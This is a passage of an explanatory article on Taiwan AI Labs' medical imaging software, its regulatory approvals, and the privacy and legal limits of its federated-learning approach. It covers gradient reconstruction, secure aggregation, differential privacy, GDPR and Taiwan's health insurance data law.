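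VBrain has somewhat better evidence of this kind. In an earlier study that Wang and colleagues describe, clinicians read five cases with and without the software. They worked more efficiently, agreed more closely and detected 12% more lesions with it, though five cases are too few to conclude much about ordinary practice. DeepMets might help doctors in the same way, but its maker would need to test this. A lighter review is defensible for a product whose every output a doctor has to check, but the protection then depends on doctors actually checking.

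The clearance also applies to a particular version of the software. The FDA can agree in advance to a plan that lets a company update its model within set limits, but DeepMets has no such plan. If Taiwan Medical Imaging retrained the model with more hospitals and this significantly changed its performance, the company might have to apply again. Even if an alliance of hospitals improved a shared model every month, American patients would not automatically get the improved version.

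### Approvals in other countries

The TFDA approved DeepMets as medical software in September 2022, according to APAC CIOOutlook's *DeepMets by Taiwan AI Labs to deploy in Southeast Asia* (2023). Manongdo gives the year as 2019. The 2022 date is more likely to be right because the magazine published it only a year later and specified the month. Neither article specifies which patients or uses the Taiwanese licence covers.

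The magazine reported that Vietnam followed with an official approval in 2023, again without giving its scope. By December 2024, some Vietnamese medical centres were using the software. Approval of DeepMets in the Philippines was still pending at the time of the Manila forum. Gerardo Legaspi, the director of the Philippine General Hospital, said that the hospital would weigh the costs and benefits once the national regulator had approved it.

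The 2023 article mentions European certification for the lab's medical products in general, but it does not name DeepMets or identify a certificate, so the European Union does not belong on this list.

DeepBT is a similar product that marks brain tumours. NYCU describes it as the result of a separate research project, which drew on Taipei Veterans General's large collection of Gamma Knife images. In April 2026 the FDA cleared a version called DeepBT Detector-Plus for another company, AItewan BioMedical Technology. Neither the clearance nor any test of DeepBT is evidence about DeepMets.

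### The chest X-ray software

The lab's work on chest X-rays reached hospitals earlier. By May 2020 it had trained a model on more than 40,000 images, about 5,000 of them from patients with COVID-19, AmCham Taiwan (2020) reported. Tu said the lab had installed the model in the NHI's central database to check every chest X-ray that hospitals uploaded, and that this would eventually cut the wait for a result from a week to minutes. The model was already trained and analyzed images in a central database, so this was not federated learning. Taipei Medical University (2021) also described using the lab's system at its hospital to show doctors where pneumonia was located in suspected COVID-19 cases.

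The TFDA formally approved the system later, on 27 May 2021, during an outbreak in Taiwan. It allowed Taiwan Medical Imaging to sell the system on a special-case basis, for use alongside laboratory and rapid tests, according to AI Taiwan's *CORONAVIRUS/Taiwan approves AI-based detection system for COVID-19*. Because this was an emergency decision, it does not show that the software would have passed an ordinary review. The Taipei Times (2021) quoted the same TFDA official, Wu Ting-yao, as saying that Tu owned the company. This is the clearest public statement about the company's ownership, but it is not easily reconciled with later descriptions of the company as the lab's subsidiary.

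Lee Chien-chang, an emergency physician at National Taiwan University Hospital, said that the system was 80% accurate in clinical trials. That figure means little without the number of infected patients in the trials. If one patient in five had COVID-19, a program that classified every patient as healthy would also have been 80% accurate. Lee suggested that, with the software, a hospital would not need to test all its staff immediately if a case appeared there. This seems optimistic, because people can carry the virus without any visible change in their lungs.

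The lab's tuberculosis software, DeepChex, is a better-established type of product, which looks for signs of the disease on chest X-rays and can help health workers where there is no radiologist. The Stop TB Partnership's *Artificial intelligence-powered computer-aided detection (CAD) software* describes a project that used such software and portable X-ray machines to screen over 430,000 people between late 2021 and 2023, and found almost 14,000 with tuberculosis. This is good evidence for the approach, but the total combines several products and is not a test of DeepChex. APAC CIOOutlook reported that the lab said in 2023 that the Stop TB programme had invited it to become a supplier, but the invitation does not show that the programme bought the software or that the software reads X-rays accurately.

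## What the privacy claim covers

According to 元氣網's report of the March 2025 speech in Kaohsiung, Tu said that with federated learning, patient data never leaves the hospital and whoever holds the data keeps control of it. He said this is more efficient as well as more private, and contrasted it with an American preference for gathering data in one place. He called the EU's AI Act and its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the strictest rules of their kind in the world, and said the lab's method fully meets both.

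Much of the security argument is sound. With no central store of scans, someone who breaks into the project's server gets only a model and some model updates, which are much harder to exploit. The organisers can't pass on records they never received, and a hospital that dislikes the next project can decline to run it. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* that each hospital still deals directly with its own patients, so it can tell them about a project, ask for their consent and leave their records out if they change their minds.

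Federated learning does not fix weak security on a hospital's own computers, and it makes each hospital slightly vulnerable to break-ins at the others. Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues warn in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* that an intruder in one participant's system may be able to infer the others' data. Anyone with access to the server and its updates could try the same. The team, from an American university hospital and NVIDIA, thinks a malicious insider is unlikely and worries more about projects with outside partners.

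### How an update can reveal a scan

The smallest useful example is a model with one linear layer and a bias. It multiplies each pixel x_j of a scan by a weight w_j, adds up the results, and adds one more number, the bias b:

y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + b

Suppose the right answer for this scan is t, and training tries to reduce the loss L = ½(y − t)². The gradient of a weight is the rate at which L changes as that weight changes. Here the gradients are:

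∂L/∂w_j = (y − t) × x_j

∂L/∂b = y − t

The gradient of each weight is the error times the corresponding pixel, and the gradient of the bias is the error. Dividing a weight's gradient by the bias's gradient therefore gives the pixel. If the error is 0.4 and the weight gradients are 0.08, 0.32 and 0.20, the pixels are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Doing this for every weight recovers the whole scan, unless the error is zero.

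In federated averaging, the hospital sends back changed weights instead of gradients, but the same division still works. The server has the weights it sent out, so it can calculate how much each one changed. After a single training step, that change is the weight's gradient times a constant, which cancels in the division.

Real training is harder to reverse, partly because hospitals train on batches. Suppose a second scan goes through in the same step, with an error of −0.1. The server now sees only the two scans' gradients added together:

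| | Error | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Second scan | −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Result of the division | 0.3 (sum) | 0.07 | 1.03 | 0.37 |

The division now produces a blend that looks like neither scan. If white is 1, one of its pixels is brighter than white.

Many local steps mix the scans' contributions further. A hospital with 600 scans that trains in batches of 20 and goes through its data five times takes 150 steps before it sends an update. The server receives only the total change, to which each scan has contributed five times, with a different error each time.

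The division also depends on a layer that has a separate weight for every pixel, but deep networks for images usually begin with small filters that slide across the whole picture, so each filter's gradient is a sum over thousands of positions. An attacker then has to guess a set of scans, compute the update they would produce, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one. Several different guesses may match about equally well.

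None of this guarantees privacy, because one unit in a wide layer may respond to only a single scan in the batch, and the division then returns that scan exactly. A dishonest server could choose the starting weights to make this more likely. A hospital that contributes a handful of rare cases in small batches, and reports after every step, is much more exposed than one that trains on thousands of scans for several passes, though both can be described as "federated".

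Researchers disagree somewhat about how worried hospitals should be. Malpetti and colleagues accept that deep networks can leak individual records through their updates, and cite genetics research that identified a person from a simple model using just 25 genes. But they also cite a review that found many attacks on federated learning feasible only under unrealistic assumptions, and they expect ordinary security measures to stop most attempts. In *Assessing the Evolution and Influence of Medical Open Databases on Biomedical Research*, Yang, Pan and colleagues name data reconstruction attacks as a weakness of federated learning. Several of them work at Taipei Veterans General, the hospital that developed DeepMets with the lab, so at least some of the lab's partners know about the problem.

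In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has someone's record tests whether the model was trained on it, for example by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If every patient in the training data had brain metastases, a positive result reveals that person's diagnosis. The attack can work on a finished model however the developers trained it, so keeping the records in the hospital does not prevent it.

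### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any single one. In one common design, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the earlier example of federated averaging, hospitals A, B and C contributed 0.25, 0.09 and 0.02 to a shared weight of 0.36. Suppose A and B agree on 0.70, A and C on 0.40, and B and C on 0.15:

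| Hospital | True contribution | Secret numbers | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | + 0.70 + 0.40 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.09 | − 0.70 + 0.15 | −0.46 |
| C | 0.02 | − 0.40 − 0.15 | −0.53 |
| Sum | 0.36 | 0 | **0.36** |

The server gets the right total from three numbers that are meaningless on their own. Real systems use very large random whole numbers so that the size of a masked value also reveals nothing.

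The result is exact apart from rounding, so the model loses essentially no accuracy. The method requires extra computing and many more messages, which Malpetti and colleagues say can limit the number of participants. They recommend a version called SecAgg+, in which each participant communicates with only some of the others and training can continue if one drops out. For an alliance the size of Kaohsiung's, the number of messages should be manageable.

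Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update in a sum, which gives less protection when the alliance is small. If three of the four Kaohsiung hospitals pooled their updates, they could subtract them from the total and recover the fourth's. With two hospitals, each can always work out the other's update. Secure aggregation also makes it harder for the server to detect a faulty or sabotaged update from one hospital, and it doesn't limit what the finished model reveals about its training data.

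Differential privacy, which limits any one person's influence on the result, deals with the finished model too. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.1, so an attacker can learn almost nothing from the result about whether that person took part. With ε = 1, it is about 2.7. If δ is zero, an attacker who is initially 50% sure that a patient was in the data could become at most 73% sure. Developers usually provide this guarantee by capping the influence of each record and adding random noise. A patient with several scans in the data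 gets a weaker guarantee if the procedure protects only one scan at a time.

The noise reduces accuracy. Malpetti and colleagues note that the loss is greater for groups with few patients in the training data, which models often already serve worst. Hoang's master's dissertation, *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2025), shows how difficult it is to balance privacy and accuracy for brain scans. Hoang simulated groups of two to four hospitals and trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease on MRI. With two hospitals, a method that adjusted the noise during training reached 80.4% accuracy, 5 to 7 percentage points higher than with fixed noise. The main test set had only 100 scans, so the difference is about five to seven scans and could partly be due to chance.

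The training curves in Hoang's dissertation cover values of ε from 100 to 2,000. At ε = 100, the multiplier has 44 digits, so the mathematical guarantee rules out practically nothing, although the noise may still hinder a real attacker. Even at that value, fixed noise caused the training error to keep rising. Hoang calls the protection rigorous, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. A hospital therefore learns very little from a claim that a system uses differential privacy unless it also knows the value of ε.

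The lab has built a differential privacy module into Harmonia, but the module's existence does not show whether any hospital project uses it, or with what ε. Judging by 元氣網's report, Tu mentioned neither differential privacy nor secure aggregation in the Kaohsiung speech. A general audience would hardly expect such details, so the omission is not evidence that the lab doesn't use these techniques.

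### Does the approach meet European law?

The GDPR applies to information about a person whom somebody could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used", so whether it covers model updates depends on how realistic the attacks are. Malpetti and colleagues describe a European pilot study whose participants treated the exchanged gradients as pseudonymised data, which somebody could still link to a person using further information. The GDPR treats such data as personal. The participants concluded that federated analysis needed the same protection as ordinary data sharing. They signed agreements like those for a multi-hospital clinical trial and obtained approval from their ethics committees.

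This was one group's cautious choice, and no court ruling supports it. Malpetti and colleagues think some updates may deserve less strict treatment. For a simple model trained on many patients at each site, an update may contain no more information than the summary tables that journals routinely publish. With stronger encryption or differential privacy, regulators might eventually treat other updates as anonymous. But updates from a deep network for medical images are currently poor candidates for less strict treatment.

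The pilot study's participants were joint controllers: they decided together why and how to use the data, and they shared the legal responsibility. An organisation that only runs the server would normally be a processor, with duties set by contract. Even so, it can be unclear which institution is accountable for what, and Bottomly and colleagues list this among the main risks of federated learning. They propose that hospitals match their checks to the sensitivity of the data and the complexity of the model. Under their scheme, a large image network trained on patients' scans for use in diagnosis would count as high risk and need the fullest review.

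Tu's claim that the approach "fully" meets European law is thus too strong, because compliance also depends on each project's agreements, security and legal basis. The AI Act also has requirements that have little to do with where data is stored. Malpetti and colleagues mention reducing bias, making models robust, providing human oversight and assessing high-risk systems. They argue that federated learning makes compliance easier, and this more modest claim seems right. 元氣網 reported that at the event where Tu spoke, Tsai Yi-shan of National Cheng Kung University Hospital asked for faster work on data-use guidelines and de-identification standards, which suggests that hospitals do not regard the legal questions as settled in Taiwan either.

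### Training data that nobody can see whole

Some of the privacy gain creates an ethical problem that Hatherley and colleagues (2025) call the "double black box". Doctors already cannot follow how a neural network reaches its answer, and with federated learning they also cannot inspect the data it learned from.

Doctors hardly ever inspect training data, and a hospital that buys DeepMets cannot browse the Gamma Knife cases behind it. But the developer of a centrally trained model can open its training scans when something goes wrong, and a regulator could ask to see them. In a federated project, each hospital can look only at its own part of the data, so errors that come from differences in labelling are hard to trace.

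The site-by-site records and test results that GovTech recommends would reduce the problem. For a doctor deciding whether to use a model, a good test on similar patients is probably more useful than seeing the training scans. Such a test is less helpful for finding out why the model fails.

### What patients have agreed to

A patient may object to a use of their records even if nobody else ever sees them. Taiwan's highest-profile health data dispute, over the NHI database, was about this kind of objection. In 2012 several people told the insurer not to release their data to third parties for purposes other than insurance. The insurer turned them down and they lost in the administrative courts, as Justice Hsieh Ming-yang (謝, 2022) recounts in a partial dissent. Seven petitioners took the matter to the Constitutional Court in December 2017, according to the court's official summary (憲法法庭, 2022).

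The court decided the case on 12 August 2022 in *111年憲判字第13號* (Judgment 111-Hsien-Pan-13). It upheld a clause in the Personal Data Protection Act that lets government agencies and academic institutions use medical records for necessary research if the result cannot identify anyone. It warned, however, that the country's rules risked being unconstitutional because Taiwan had no independent supervisor for personal data. But it ruled against the insurance database itself, because no law set out clearly who could store, transfer and use the data, or for what, and because people had no way to stop the reuse of their records. Parliament had three years to fix both faults.

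Some justices wanted the ruling to go further. In *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書* (2022), Justice Hsu Tzong-li rejected the view that removing identities is enough to justify reusing sensitive records. Hsu noted that the state collects insurance data by compulsion and was passing it on without people's knowledge or prior consent. Justice Huang Jau-yuan (黃, 2022), joined by four colleagues, thought the majority had mostly asked for a proper statute. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights (2022), which had campaigned against the practice since 2012, welcomed the ruling as a "ray of sunshine".

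The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the insurer began accepting opt-out requests on 12 August 2025, the day the deadline expired. The legislature passed the statute that December, and it took effect on 10 August 2026, according to 東森美洲電視's *健保新法上路！違規最高罰1千萬 一情況恐關10年* (2026).

The *National Health Insurance Data Management Act* (Ministry of Health and Welfare, 2025, official English text) gives people the right to stop the reuse of all or part of their insurance data. The insurer must mark the record within 30 days. Guidance from August 2025 lists medical images among the categories people can withhold separately. People can reverse an opt-out, and it does not affect their insurance, according to the insurer's leaflet, *全民健康保險資料管理條例 QA* (健保署, 2025).

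The right to opt out has limits. The act suspended new research applications for its first 30 days, and treats anyone who did not object in that time as having consented. This is consent only in a legal sense, since many people will never have heard of the choice. People can opt out later, but this does not undo earlier uses. Government agencies performing their legal duties can still obtain the data, as can agencies responding to an immediate danger to people or property.

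Under the act, data can also stay in place without federated learning. Approved researchers have to work at a site designated by the ministry or the insurer, and may take away only aggregated data or statistical results, according to the insurer's leaflet. The records are all in one central database, which carries the usual risk of a break-in, but they are not sent to the researchers.

For the lab, the ban on applications for commercial profit may matter most. Only public bodies, hospitals, universities and similar institutions can apply. A company that wanted to tune a product today on nationwide data like that used for DeepMets could not itself request such data from the insurer. A hospital could apply for a research project, and the act provides for the possibility that research may lead to profits by requiring a share of any industrial benefit within 15 years to go to the insurance fund.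 But applicants may use their results only for the purpose in the approved plan, and the results must contain nothing that could identify a person directly or indirectly. The act does not specify whether a trained model that is open to membership inference would break this rule.

The act covers only data that the insurer collects and processes. If a hospital in Kaohsiung trains a federated model on scans from its own archive, other law governs that use. The act does not require the insurer to tell hospitals when a patient opts out, so the patient's own hospital may keep using the scans without knowing about the objection. The patient, meanwhile, might reasonably believe that opting out with the insurer stops anyone from training AI on their scans.

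Tu ended the Kaohsiung speech by promising that data stays in "your" home and decisions stay in "your" hands. In a hospital alliance, "your" refers to the hospital. Patients also need a way to decide, and federated learning allows for one. Yang and colleagues describe "dynamic consent" systems in Taiwan that let people change their data-sharing preferences over time. A hospital could check such a system before each round of training and leave out anyone who had withdrawn. The model would still carry some influence from earlier rounds that used their scans, and removing it would generally mean retraining the model without them.
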